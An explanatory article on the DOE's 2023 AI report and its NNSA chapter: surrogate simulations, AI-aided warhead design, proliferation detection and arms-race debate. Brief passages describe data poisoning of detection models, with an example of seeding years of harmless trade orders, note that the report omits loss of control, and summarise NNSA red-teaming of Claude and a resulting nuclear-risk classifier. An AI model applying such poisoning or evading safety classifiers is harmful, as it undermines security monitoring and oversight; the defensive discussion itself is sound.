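# National security and nuclear missions in the US Department of Energy's 2023 report "AI for Science, Energy, and Security"

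## The report, its authors and the nuclear agency behind it

The US Department of Energy (DOE) pays for much of the country's physical science and is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. In May 2023 six of its 17 national laboratories published a report on what artificial intelligence could do for both kinds of work. The report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, by Carter, Feddema and colleagues, draws together three workshops that the laboratories held in the summer of 2022. Two parts of DOE guided the workshops. The Office of Science funds open research, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains nuclear weapons and works against their spread.

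Most of the report concerns climate models, fusion, new materials, the power grid and the computing they all need. NNSA has one of the nineteen chapters and scattered passages elsewhere, but its laboratories supplied half of the six-member programme committee. Rob Neely of Lawrence Livermore, Jason Pruet of Los Alamos and John Feddema of Sandia came from the three NNSA laboratories that design and engineer American nuclear weapons. The other members were Jonathan Carter of Lawrence Berkeley, Doug Kothe of Oak Ridge and Rick Stevens of Argonne. The report lists another 39 people as key contributors.

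### A weapons agency without weapons tests

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992. Until then, designers who doubted a warhead could explode one and measure the result. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) traces NNSA's reliance on supercomputers to 1992. Stockpile stewardship replaced testing, and it uses simulation, smaller experiments and inspection to keep the weapons safe and reliable. Every year the NNSA laboratories assess the stockpile and report on it to the president. The weapons' materials change as they age, and the laboratories cannot check the effects by exploding a warhead.

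The Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) programme supplies both the computers and the codes for the simulations. In a talk on ASC's aims, Thuc Hoang of NNSA said the codes are used to investigate defects that inspectors find, support the life extension programmes that refurbish old warheads, and inform the annual assessment. Checking the codes is a large enough job to have its own subprogramme in NNSA's *ASC Implementation Plan for FY19*, alongside those for physics models and software.

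Simulation is an imperfect stand-in for a test, because no computer can resolve all the physics. According to Carter and colleagues, making a present three-dimensional simulation ten times finer would take a computer ten thousand times more powerful. Ten times finer in each of three dimensions means a thousand times as many cells, and the time steps must also be about ten times shorter. So scientists pick the least approximate calculation their computers can handle, and accept some risk that an effect too small for the grid will spoil the answer. The National Academies, in a study of computing for NNSA, expected the agency's demand for computing to keep growing as the stockpile ages, and named AI as one possible addition to it.

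AI is used here mainly to reduce computing time. A surrogate model is a fast learned model that reproduces the output of a slow physics simulation. Researchers run the slow code a limited number of times on chosen inputs, train the model on those inputs and the resulting outputs, and then use the model instead of the code. Carter and colleagues report that one surrogate in fusion research ran more than 5,000 times faster than the plasma code whose output it was trained on.

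A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. One trained on decades of weapons documents could summarise a defect report and also help search for the cause of the defect. Carter and colleagues sometimes call such a model a "master model". A digital twin is a computer model of just one particular object or system, and its users keep it up to date with data from the real thing. Ahrens and colleagues want to use digital twins of whole weapons, corrected with inspection data, to forecast how the weapons will age.

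A weapons laboratory needs to know how far to trust any of these before using it. Verification means checking that a code solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that the equations match reality. A code may correctly solve the equations in a model of polymer foam even though real foam crushes differently. Uncertainty quantification covers the methods for estimating how far to trust a prediction. Oldfield and Feddema (2021), in *The ASC Advanced Machine Learning Initiative at Sandia National Laboratories*, describe a small example, a model that uses test signals to sort weapon components by condition. The Sandia team planned to separate the uncertainty caused by noise, which more data cannot remove, from the uncertainty caused by lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. They could then use their limited tests where more data would help.

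### What came before 2022

DOE's laboratories had already held four workshops on AI in 2019, and their 2020 report, *AI for Science*, covered 16 areas of application. Berkeley Lab describes the 2023 report as a follow-up, but the argument had changed. Carter and colleagues write that in 2019 large gains seemed likely to come from grassroots adoption, with each research group trying the new methods on its own problems. By 2023 they thought this approach would bring DOE only incremental progress.

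AI models had grown larger. The largest had developed abilities that nobody had planned, and training them took more computing than even the biggest simulation projects. A single research group cannot train a model of that size. One foundation model can also serve many groups, while a traditional simulation code usually serves the team that wrote it. Both points favour a central programme over scattered projects. ChatGPT reached 100 million users while the authors were compiling the report, and they cite this as a sign of urgency.

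ASC had already launched its own machine-learning initiative in fiscal year 2019, which began in October 2018. The initiative spanned the three NNSA laboratories and aimed to speed up weapons design and improve the inspection of the stockpile. Oldfield and Feddema list eleven projects at Sandia alone for fiscal year 2022. These projects are modest and specific, and they give a better idea of what the work involves than the sweeping language of the 2023 report.

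One concerned materials such as polymer foams. The traditional equations for how foam deforms obey the laws of physics, but their errors were too large for weapons work. A purely learned model would have needed far more measurements than anyone had. The team therefore kept the traditional model and trained a second, learned model only on the gap between its predictions and the data:

prediction = physics model + learned correction

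The combination did best. It needs less data than a learned model working alone, since the physics already does most of the job.

Another project used genetic programming, a method that breeds and selects formulas over many generations, to look for equations describing how metals fail. Working from 400 data points over 32,000 generations, it found a formula equivalent to the Gurson model, a standard equation for how small voids weaken metal. The slides give the reason for rediscovering a known result as "model credibility". This is sensible, because a method that fails on problems with known answers shouldn't be trusted on new ones, although success on a known problem is only weak evidence that it will work on new ones.

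A third project, new for 2022, aimed to find the causes of manufacturing defects in neutron tubes, the components that supply neutrons to start a warhead's chain reaction. The plan had two stopping points in its first half-year. If good and bad tubes did not separate in the data, a causal model might not be possible. If the team then could not build a classifier, they would stop because the data lacked the necessary information. Developers of commercial AI seldom have to consider whether enough data exists.

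### The summer of 2022 and what NNSA asked for

The three workshops took place at Tennessee State University in June, the University of California, Davis, in July and Bowie State University in August. Each lasted three days. Participants spent the first day in ten parallel sessions on applications and the second in ten on mathematics, software, data and hardware, and a smaller group stayed on to write. Security was a minor theme. Only two of the thirty descriptions of application sessions explicitly mention weapons work. One, on automated manufacturing, gives "pits" (the plutonium cores of warheads) as an example, and the other, on robots in hostile environments, refers to NNSA materials. A session at Davis dealt with "emerging threats in the AI era".

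Accounts of the attendance differ. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility reported in its press release, *Visionary report unveils ambitious roadmap to harness the power of AI*, that more than 1,000 people attended the 2022 workshops, which were held in the last summer before ChatGPT's release. Carter and colleagues give "well over a thousand" for all seven workshops, including those in 2019, and their list of registrants for 2022 has roughly 400 names. The press release seems to have combined the two years. Several NNSA officials registered for the 2022 workshops, including Hoang. Industry took part mostly as a supplier of hardware. People registered from Google, IBM, Nvidia and other chip and computer makers such as AMD, Cerebras, Graphcore and SambaNova, but nobody registered from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta.

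Ron Oldfield, who managed a scientific machine-learning group at Sandia, presented NNSA's own view in a twenty-minute talk on the morning of 16 August. *AI for Security* (Oldfield, 2022) covered seven kinds of mission problem and explained why the data for each are difficult to work with. Detecting counterfeit or ageing parts in the stockpile means working with very few examples. Large physics experiments yield rich data, but rarely and at great expense. In tracking nuclear proliferation, there may be no ground truth to check a model against. Commercial AI methods were developed on internet data, where examples cost almost nothing, and they assume plenty of examples.

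Ahrens and colleagues later estimated that a good model may need tens of thousands to millions of training samples. NNSA has relatively few full-scale experiments and a limited set of old underground tests, so they propose filling the gap with simulated data. This is reasonable, but a model trained on simulations also learns their errors, and correcting those errors depends heavily on the few real measurements.

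Oldfield also said that weapons work needs verification, validation and uncertainty quantification to a "somewhat unique" standard, although he thought much of the underlying research was the same as in open science. For automatic target recognition, a military application, his slides list a "desire to reduce or remove human in the loop". A year later, Ahrens and colleagues were more cautious about high-consequence decisions in general. They wrote that until researchers settle the questions of trust, NNSA should limit AI to validated solutions or keep a person in the process. The two statements concern different missions, but they show that "AI for security" covered uses with quite different tolerances for error.

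Oldfield argued that NNSA needed industry's help. "We simply cannot do this on our own", one slide reads. NNSA already drew on billions of dollars of private investment, but it could not expect technology that companies had thrown "over the fence" to work. He wanted partnership with vendors, universities and the Office of Science, modelled on the Exascale Computing Project, in which ASC and its open-science counterpart had developed software together for machines that do a billion billion calculations a second. That arrangement let people collaborate in the open on tools for a classified mission, and by his account it took years to get right.

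### Chapter 10 and the standing of the document

The report has four parts. The first (chapters 1 to 6) describes six approaches, including surrogate models, foundation models and autonomous laboratories. The second (chapters 7 to 10) applies them to DOE's missions. The third (chapters 11 to 15) covers the software, mathematics, workflows, data and hardware they share. The last (chapters 16 to 19) is about whether DOE has the staff, computers and data infrastructure to do this work. A reader interested only in nuclear security can start with Chapter 10 (pages 93 to 103), but some of the boldest claims about weapons design are in the introduction, and the methods they depend on are in the first part.

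Chapter 10 poses five "grand challenges". Four cover the life of a weapon, from new materials to inspection in service, and one covers detecting nuclear proliferation. The four weapons challenges follow, stage by stage, the strategy that ASC was already writing. Carter and colleagues say that ASC's earlier planning meetings gave the report a "significant baseline", and they refer readers to the forthcoming strategy, which NNSA released in March 2024. Feddema, Neely and Pruet, the three committee members from NNSA's laboratories, all co-wrote that strategy, as did Oldfield. The two documents nearly always agree, but their agreement reflects the view of one group of experts, not two. Members of a 2023 study by JASON, an independent group that advises the government on technical matters, did have the chance to comment on the strategy.

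The U.S. Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023) has no legal force and commits no money. Its catalogue record lists it as an Argonne technical report, ANL-22/91, sponsored by the Office of Science and NNSA. Laboratory staff were thus advising the agencies that fund them about work that the laboratories would carry out. That is a reason to look elsewhere for support for their claims, particularly where they warn of what will happen without new investment. The advice may still be right, though, and few people outside the laboratories know the weapons codes well enough to give it.

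The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (SEAB), which formally advises the head of the department, gave some support to the call to coordinate. Its working group on AI included a retired admiral, a university programme chair and a company chief executive. SEAB (2020) found groundbreaking work in the laboratories, including those that support NNSA, but no coordinated strategy for the whole department, and warned that this put DOE at risk of falling behind. The finding supports the case for a common programme but does not show whether AI will speed up weapons work. Oldfield told his audience in 2022 that the workshops would "likely influence future NNSA investments". They could do no more than influence decisions, because a department-wide programme needed a proposal from DOE, which came in 2024 under the name FASST, and then money from Congress.

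## The case for using AI to maintain and build nuclear weapons

The argument for using AI in weapons work is mainly that it could save time. Carter and colleagues say major warhead refurbishments run on average 3.5 years behind their original schedules, but they give no source for the figure. Producing the first finished weapon of a new or refurbished type, known as the first production unit, takes more than a decade. Their most ambitious goal is to shorten this to "a much shorter timeframe", but they don't say how short.

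"AI for Science, Energy, and Security" places much of the delay in the first half of development. Whenever the requirements or budget change, or a part turns out to be hard to make, the core team needs a few months to redo its plans. NNSA also runs several programmes at once. In October 2025, David Beck, the nominee to head its weapons programmes, described seven warhead efforts to the Senate (The Washington Times, 2025). These efforts rely on the same laboratories and factories, so a delay in one can hold up others.

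### From new materials to ageing weapons

Chapter 10 follows a weapon through its life, beginning with materials. Carter and colleagues want an AI system that finds materials that are safer and better suited to extreme conditions, such as safer high explosives or polymers with chosen properties. A surrogate model running beside an experimental facility would interpret measurements as they arrived and help choose the next experiment. Supercomputers would then run hundreds to hundreds of thousands of new simulations, and the surrogate would be retrained on the simulated and measured results together. They thought doing this in near real time was beyond even the exascale computers then arriving.

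For weapon design, "AI for Science, Energy, and Security" proposes a master model of materials or of physics at several scales. It would help designers optimise a weapon for performance, ease of manufacture, quick qualification or "specialized mission needs". Designing for specialized mission needs goes beyond maintaining existing weapons.

In manufacturing, Carter and colleagues want to certify parts as the factory makes them. Factories now spend a long time inspecting and testing parts after making them. Instead, sensors would monitor each part as it takes shape, and a model trained on simulations and sensor data would check whether it meets the requirements. They call such parts "born qualified". New 3D-printed metal parts would benefit most, since they typically take ten years to get into a weapon. Overall, they think AI-enabled engineering could cut production times by half or more.

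NNSA makes very few of each product, which is a problem for AI because it learns from examples. A commercial chip factory puts each wafer through more than 700 steps and improves the process by repeating it at huge volumes. NNSA needs chips that withstand radiation, in volumes about 100,000 times smaller, so its factory improves slowly and has more setbacks. But even a small run produces terabytes of data, and Carter and colleagues hope AI can learn from that data what commercial manufacturers learn from repetition.

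Each weapon in service would have a digital twin to assess its condition and predict how long its parts will last. This would require many more sensors on the weapons than they have now. Tracing the cause of a defect can take months of staff time. Language models might shorten this by scanning hundreds of earlier reports.

The digital twins are probably the hardest of these proposals. Weapons components seldom fail, so there are few examples for training a model to recognise failure. Carter and colleagues would simulate devices with aged materials, train a classifier on the simulations and adjust it with the few real measurements. They consider some physics models mature enough to supply the synthetic data, but say that the necessary ageing models and the digital twins of ageing devices "do not yet exist".

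### A model that drafts weapon designs

The report's boldest proposal, made in its introduction, is to train a model on the entire American nuclear weapons record, including designs, production and inspection data, and even informal papers about how programmes went. Given new requirements, a budget and a schedule, the model would propose a detailed weapon design. Experts would revise the draft and use it to update their plans quickly. Carter and colleagues expect this to give NNSA a high probability of completing several programmes at once, on time and on budget.

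That is a lot to expect from faster drafting. The record is long, but it covers a limited number of designs, and the model will be most reliable when the new weapon resembles an old one. Faster drafting also helps only with delays caused by redesign. Carter and colleagues blame redesign "in no small part" for late programmes but don't say how much of the delay it causes. If redesign caused a third of a 3.5-year delay (an invented figure), even an instant draft would save only 14 months.

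### Mixing surrogates with physics codes

The scheme for speeding up simulations is much more specific. A weapons simulation combines many modules, each handling one kind of physics or one scale. Carter and colleagues would replace them gradually:

1. Find the module that takes the most computing time and train a surrogate to reproduce its output.
2. Each time the simulation calls that module, estimate the uncertainty of the surrogate's answer.
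3. If the uncertainty is low enough, use the answer. If it is too high, run the original physics module instead.
4. Add the difficult cases to the training data and retrain the surrogate, so that fewer calls need the physics module next time.

The same procedure can then be applied to the next most expensive module.

As an invented example of the time this could save, suppose one module takes 90% of the run time, its surrogate is 1,000 times faster, and 5% of calls fall back on the physics module. If the original run takes 1 unit of time, the rest of the code still takes 0.1. Running the surrogate on every call takes 0.9 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0009, and the fallback calls take 5% of 0.9, or 0.045.

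new run time = 0.1 + 0.0009 + 0.045 = 0.1459

speed-up = 1 ÷ 0.1459 ≈ 6.9

The whole run is about 6.9 times faster, not 1,000 times. A faster surrogate would hardly help, because fallback calls and unreplaced code take up almost all the remaining time. The run would be 9.9 times faster with no fallback calls, but only 3.6 times faster if 20% of calls fell back. The example leaves out the computation needed to train the surrogate and estimate its uncertainty.

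A 6.9-fold speed-up is still valuable because it would cut a month-long simulation to less than five days, and replacing more modules would cut it further. But the speed-ups of 100 to a billion times that Carter and colleagues quote for surrogates in various sciences are a poor guide to how much faster a whole weapons simulation would run.

### Results and projections

The most relevant experimental result in the report comes from fusion research at Livermore, led by Luc Peterson. His team trained a neural network on 30,000 low-fidelity simulations of fusion experiments, covering nine design parameters. They then corrected it with 19 real experiments from Omega, a laser facility at the University of Rochester. This method, called transfer learning, keeps the general patterns learned from the simulations and adjusts them using the scarce real data. The corrected network predicted later experiments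 with significantly lower error than the simulations alone.

NNSA also has many simulations and few experiments. However, Peterson's team could check its predictions against further laser shots, and nobody can do the equivalent with a complete warhead. A weapon also has far more than nine parameters, so 19 experiments might be far too few to correct a model of one.

A Los Alamos project led by Kipton Barros and Benjamin Nebgen is relevant to the search for materials. Their neural networks learn the forces between atoms from computationally intensive quantum calculations, then speed up larger simulations of how materials age and respond to shock. The system tests its own predictions to select which calculations to run next. By 2023 the team had models for several metals.

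These are real results on parts of the problem. The claims about schedules, including the halved production times, are projections, and Chapter 10 has no example of AI shortening a warhead programme.

### Checking the answers without a full test

Carter and colleagues acknowledge the main technical weakness in their chapter on surrogates. A learned model tends to be inaccurate outside the range of its training data, and when a purely statistical one fails, it is hard to tell why. A weapon may well fall outside that range because its materials have aged in an unfamiliar way or a designer has replaced one of them. The model has few failures to train on, and no full test can check its predictions.

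The fallback scheme is meant to deal with this, since an unfamiliar case should produce high uncertainty and trigger the physics code. But if a surrogate is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low, the physics code never runs. Carter and colleagues say researchers still had to work out how to give meaningful uncertainty bounds for data unlike the training data.

The problem remained open two years later. In his 2025 slides, *A National Security AI Platform*, Peer-Timo Bremer listed failure detection, uncertainty quantification, validation and verification among the areas still needing advances. Bremer is deputy director of Livermore's AI Innovation Incubator, so this assessment comes from someone who favours the technology. He added that large language models would not meet many of the laboratories' key simulation needs. In October 2025 NNSA announced a grant for a centre, led by the University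 of Virginia, that will develop AI tools to simulate conditions too difficult or costly to test. Part of the centre's purpose is to give scientists confidence in the results, according to the University of Utah's *The Tuolumne Supercomputer at LLNL* (2025).

One response is to build more of the known physics into the surrogate. Such models are usually more reliable outside their training data, but they run more slowly.

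Another reply is that the lack of full tests also affects traditional codes, which the laboratories already rely on. In Scripps News' *How AI is playing a major role in national security*, a 2025 interview, Livermore's director Kimberly Budil said 30 years of stockpile stewardship had revealed no technical need to resume testing. Livermore checks its models against fusion experiments at the National Ignition Facility, where lasers create some of the extreme conditions of a nuclear detonation. The best shot by then had released 8.6 million joules of fusion energy from just over two million joules of laser energy. Budil said every experiment makes the models a little better.

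Her evidence supports combining physics codes with experiments more than it supports using surrogates. However often the laboratories compare a surrogate with its parent code, agreement shows only that the surrogate reproduces the code, including its errors.

The objection is weaker for the many parts of a weapon that engineers can test. Sandia National Laboratories flew a rocket to measure the forces and vibration that components of a new weapon system would experience. Engineers could then use the flight data in their models instead of estimates, according to Sandia's *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*.

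Resuming full nuclear tests to settle the remaining doubts would have serious drawbacks. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists expected other countries to follow the United States in testing and use the tests to catch up on nuclear knowledge. Budil estimated that preparing a single test would take about two years, "with many caveats".

There is therefore a strong case for using surrogates to search thousands of possible designs, then checking the few that look best with physics codes and experiments. The case for certifying a weapon on a surrogate's prediction alone is much weaker. NNSA's strategy makes a similar distinction in the limits it sets on AI in high-consequence decisions.

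### What NNSA had done by 2026

In NNSA's AI strategy, Ahrens and colleagues report surrogate models up to 1,000 times faster than direct simulation, with "only limited degradation in accuracy". They also suggest that AI could screen parts for defects in real time, much as it helps doctors read medical images. But they set no target for how many years AI should cut from a warhead programme.

The report's most concrete plan, for fiscal year 2024, was to adapt foundation models to classified data and produce a knowledge assistant for weapons designers. The assistant would mainly help new staff learn what earlier designers had done. This is much more modest than using the weapons record to draft a new design, and mistakes would be easier to catch because a designer could look up the original documents.

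Beck told the Senate that by October 2025 NNSA was using AI in work to maintain and modernise every warhead in the stockpile. The Washington Times account of his answers includes no figures for time or money saved. The Department of Energy's *AI*, a short online summary, said that NNSA was "exploring" AI across the weapons life cycle and that it "may be possible" to drastically cut the time to field a new weapon.

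In June 2026, NNSA announced Aires Tide, a vehicle that carries no warhead and measures the heat and vibration a weapon would experience on the way to its target. According to Aerospace Testing International, engineers used AI to design its internal shape and structure, including where to put components such as sensors. They then 3D-printed it. NNSA (2026) said the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to make than with traditional manufacturing. In May, NNSA scientists had carried out two successful flight tests, dropping the vehicle from 32,000 feet over Utah. The display model is 11 feet tall, but a photograph in Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* shows a balloon carrying a scaled-down version, so the tests may not have used the full-size vehicle.

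The figures are impressive, but NNSA's announcement doesn't identify the earlier project used for comparison or how much of the saving came from 3D printing. Sandia's project leaders told SIGNAL Media that bringing AI into the mechanical design was groundbreaking. Aires Tide is good evidence that AI can help design and build hardware quickly when engineers can test it in flight, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can predict how a warhead will age or perform. No one yet knows whether AI shortens a complete warhead programme, because such a programme takes more than a decade and none could have started with these tools and finished by 2026.

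### Faster design and new weapons

Another objection is that governments might use the speed to build new kinds of nuclear weapons instead of finishing refurbishments on time, and rivals might respond with new weapons of their own.

The laboratories had new weapons in mind from the start. Carter and colleagues wanted to shorten the time needed to field "new weapons systems", and Ahrens and colleagues wanted the weapons complex to respond faster in designing future warheads. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, went further in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026), writing that he wanted "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already planned, soon enough to influence adversaries' decisions. He named AI as the chief technology for achieving this and presented Aires Tide as a proof of concept.

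Williams acknowledged that tailored weapons raise questions about an arms race. He answered that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, and that the ability to field such weapons quickly discourages rivals from seeking an advantage with new ones. He also distinguished the use of AI to design and build warheads from decisions to launch them, which remain with the president.

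The deterrence argument has some force, since a rival gains less from a new weapon if the United States can respond to it quickly. But Carter and colleagues thought it "virtually certain" that others were developing similar simulation tools. If so, rivals could also respond quickly, and each country would have a reason to prepare for whatever the other might soon build. Keeping the launch decision with the president doesn't remove that reason.

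New designs also make the validation problem worse. The more a weapon differs from those tested before 1992, the less useful the existing data are for predicting its behavior, and the less reason NNSA has to trust a model trained on them. NNSA would then be relying on AI for the weapons whose performance it is least able to check.

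## Detecting nuclear proliferation and guarding against hostile uses of AI

NNSA must also detect when others are trying to build a nuclear weapon, which is the job of its Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation. Carter and colleagues propose a separate grand challenge for this office, to build an AI system that can quickly detect, locate and characterise foreign work on nuclear fuel and weapons anywhere in the world, as well as nuclear explosions and movements of nuclear material.

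Carter and colleagues argue that proliferation is becoming easier to hide. NNSA used to watch mainly large states with known nuclear programmes, but advances in technology now let a country produce significant quantities of weapons material with a small plant and few staff. Analysts still review much of the evidence themselves, and Carter and colleagues don't think this can continue as the search widens to small sites worldwide.

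Some of the evidence of proliferation is indirect, such as scientific papers, shipping documents and social media posts. The rest comes from sensors on satellites and on the ground, including seismic stations. Carter and colleagues doubt that collecting more data would reveal much more about a careful proliferator, so they want AI to find connections in the data NNSA already has. But they also list gaps in sensor coverage as an obstacle and say new sensors may be necessary.

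Chapter 10 names five programmes already under way:

- MINOS (Multi-Informatics for Nuclear Operations Scenarios) combines many kinds of physical measurement to detect and describe activity at nuclear sites.
- ADAPD (Advanced Data Analytics for Proliferation Detection) combines data with physics models to catch low-profile programmes early.
- Persistent Dynamics tries to optimise detection in real time.
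- Steel Thread applies foundation models to proliferation problems.
- Low Yield Nuclear Monitoring combines several sensing methods to make detection more sensitive.

### A month of watching a reactor

*Tracking Material Transfers at a Nuclear Facility with Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (Dayman, Hite and colleagues, 2021) describes a MINOS test at Oak Ridge. The laboratory has a research reactor next to a radiochemical plant, and workers move irradiated material between them in a cask of steel, concrete and water. The team tried to spot these trips using six radiation detectors outside the buildings and along the roads.

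Radioactive materials can usually be identified by the gamma rays they emit at characteristic energies, but the cask blocks or scatters almost all of these. Neutrons from the cargo also react with the cask, and the team thought these reactions produced the unusually high-energy gamma rays they detected as it passed. For each minute of data from each detector, they calculated a single number showing how far the radiation had shifted towards high energies. They counted a sharp departure from the recent median as an alarm.

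Rain can set off the detectors because it washes radon, a natural radioactive gas, out of the air. An earlier method, which combined vehicle sounds with simple radiation counts, had given many false alarms. The team therefore trained a neural network on the pattern of alarms across all six detectors over 20 minutes. Unlike rain, a truck should trip the detectors one after another along a known route.

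The team had too few real transfers to train the network, so they simulated vehicles driving around the site and the alarms the vehicles would cause. They then ran the network on real data from May 2020, and it picked out four of roughly 2,200 periods of 20 minutes. One was a known transfer. The team hadn't yet explained the other three, although the raw data showed that something unusual had happened.

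An analyst can check four periods far more easily than 2,200. But one confirmed transfer is not enough to show how many the method would miss. The team also knew the routes in advance, whereas a foreign government hiding a weapons programme would not disclose its routes or let NNSA put detectors beside its roads.

### Why rare events are so hard to detect

Commercial AI methods lack enough examples in proliferation detection, as they do in weapons work. Angela Sheffield, who managed NNSA's AI research in this area, wrote in C4ISRNET in 2021 that deep learning needs "big, boring datasets". Carter and colleagues say companies have little incentive to adapt their methods to nonproliferation. They expect more help from industry with hardware, because satellites, like self-driving cars, need small, low-power AI chips.

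Sheffield's remedies were to build expert knowledge into the models, combine different sources of data and generate synthetic examples. The Oak Ridge team did all three. These methods make a detector easier to train, but most of even a well-trained detector's alarms will be false if real events are rare enough.

As an invented example, suppose NNSA has one million observations, 10 of which show weapons work. A sensor that detects 90% of the real events and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the others would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

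If a second sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, investigating only when both raise an alarm keeps 90% of the 9 true alarms, or about 8, and 0.1% of the 1,000 false ones, or 1. This misses one more event than using the first sensor alone.

That improvement depends on independence. If rain or some other shared cause makes both sensors give the same false alarm in a tenth of cases, about 100 false alarms survive:

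| Sensors | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two, with independent errors | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Two, sharing a tenth of their false alarms | 8 | 101 | 7% |
| Two, with identical errors | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

A mix of sensor types is therefore more useful than many sensors of the same type. A proliferator can also defeat several types at once, for example by working underground, and then the 90% detection rate would not apply to the sites that matter most.

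The Department of Energy says AI tools are helping to detect proliferation earlier and more reliably, but its short summary gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Without both, nobody can tell how useful an alarm is. For now, the best-supported use of AI is to choose what analysts should look at first. Accusing a country of building a bomb requires much stronger evidence, and Carter and colleagues accept that officials must be able to audit a model's predictions before acting on them.

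### Rivals, poisoned data and engineered pathogens

"AI for Science, Energy, and Security" also describes AI as a source of danger. In their most developed warning, Carter and colleagues say AI could let a rival country catch up with the United States in weapons simulation without repeating decades of work. Advances in computer vision or language processing might also help with physics, so a rival could "quickly erase prior deficits in physics capabilities" with little notice.

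This is possible, but a surrogate copies the errors of the code it imitates, so a rival with poor physics codes would still need good experiments to correct those errors. The warning also weakens the case for investing to stay ahead, because if the crucial advances come from open research, rivals can use American advances too. Carter and colleagues argue that the United States needs this expertise to judge what others can do, which is a better reason to invest.

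"AI for Science, Energy, and Security" says less about attacks on the government's own models. An attacker could plant misleading examples in the training data so that the model learns something false, a technique called data poisoning. Proliferation detection seems especially exposed, since some of its data comes from social media and trade records that a proliferator can help to write. For instance, a state could place harmless orders for a sensitive component for years, so that a model learned to treat a later order for a weapons program as routine.

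In Chapter 12, on mathematics, Carter and colleagues warn that certifying a model without sound theory would create false confidence and leave the model vulnerable to such attacks. They consider such certification worse than none. Sharing one foundation model among many users would also spread any damage more widely. Chapter 10 also lists the "imminent threat posed by an adversarial AI system" as a problem, but doesn't explain what such a system would do.

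Another danger is that people will misuse powerful models. Chapter 2 gives the example of a pathogen engineered with AI to be lethal or to target people with a particular genetic profile. Carter and colleagues think a foundation model could help counter such a pathogen, and they want a "molecular discovery engine" that could go from assessing a threat to deploying a treatment in several weeks. They say developers should build models for security and medicine only in a joint effort that draws on government expertise, because these models could themselves cause harm.

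The discovery engine shows how hard it is to separate protective tools from dangerous ones. Carter and colleagues write that, with some modification, it could also design molecules for high explosives. They count this as a benefit, which it is for a weapons laboratory, but others could make similar modifications.

Chapter 16 is mostly about recruiting and training staff, but it also calls for an advisory framework on ethical questions and says that broad principles need practical procedures behind them. Chapter 12 gives the most relevant safety warning, that a poorly self-guided system could be "highly confident but wrong" and make catastrophic decisions because its picture of the world is out of date. As a safeguard, the chapter suggests physical constraints on how the system operates.

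That warning concerns a system that makes mistakes while doing its assigned job. The chapters on foundation models, NNSA, mathematics and ethics do not discuss loss of control, in which operators cannot stop an AI system from pursuing aims they never intended. This omission is serious because Chapter 12 also calls for AI systems that guide more of their own learning and need less human input.

### Whether delay or haste is more dangerous

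Carter and colleagues call the competition over AI arguably the most consequential race the nation has faced in 60 years. Chapter 10's passages on risk mostly describe what will happen if the United States doesn't invest enough. The passage on proliferation ends by predicting that nuclear weapons would spread unchecked to "unknown and unstable foreign actors", a sweeping claim for which it offers no evidence.

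There is still a good argument for hurrying. The United States can't make its rivals slow down by doing so itself. If AI shortens weapons design as much as the laboratories hope, the first country to master it could field weapons that others aren't prepared for. A country that had waited would lack the experts to assess the danger and might not recognise it in time.

The evidence that the United States was falling behind is weaker. Carter and colleagues themselves report that Oak Ridge's Frontier computer led the November 2022 world ranking, with more computing power than the next four machines combined. But the ranking includes only computers whose owners submit results, so it is a poor guide to secret ones.

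People who think racing is itself dangerous reply that countries afraid of losing will cut back on safety checks, and that a failure of very powerful AI could hurt everyone, including the winner. Suppose, for illustration, that hurrying raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 60% but also raises the chance of a disaster from 1% to 5%. Because the 10-point gain is 2.5 times the 4-point increase in risk, hurrying is worthwhile only if a disaster would be less than 2.5 times as bad as losing the race. If the rival hurries too, each country's chance of winning returns to 50%, so neither gains an advantage from the extra risk.

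Whether haste is justified therefore depends largely on how bad a disaster could be. If the worst outcome is a faulty component that engineers can find and replace, Carter and colleagues are probably right to worry more about delay. But the case for haste is much weaker if people could lose control of advanced AI. Carter and colleagues leave out that possibility, which makes the choice look easier than it is.

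Proliferation detection is a partial exception to this dispute. Carter and colleagues note that the same tools can help monitor arms control treaties. Countries are more likely to accept limits on their weapons if they can check that others comply, so faster progress on detection could make a race easier to stop.

### Testing commercial models for nuclear risk

Carter and colleagues expected the government to help build the models that might threaten national security. But private companies built the leading general-purpose models, and NNSA began testing them for nuclear risks.

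Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working with NNSA in April 2024. A company can't easily judge nuclear risks on its own, because much of the information needed to tell whether an answer is dangerous is secret. In the excerpt in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, Marina Favaro of Anthropic told WIRED that the company had put a then-leading version of Claude in a Top Secret computing environment for NNSA to test. NNSA staff then red-teamed later versions, deliberately trying to make them produce dangerous output.

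In October 2024, President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI asked DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, to develop rapid, systematic tests of whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. A month later, NNSA's Wendin Smith said in a statement for Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that there was a "national security imperative" to do such testing. NNSA now leads these tests for the whole US government.

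The most detailed public result is a classifier that NNSA and Anthropic developed together, a model that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, published in August 2025, describes how NNSA used its red-teaming to draw up a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic, which turned the list into the classifier. In a test on hundreds of synthetic prompts, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall.

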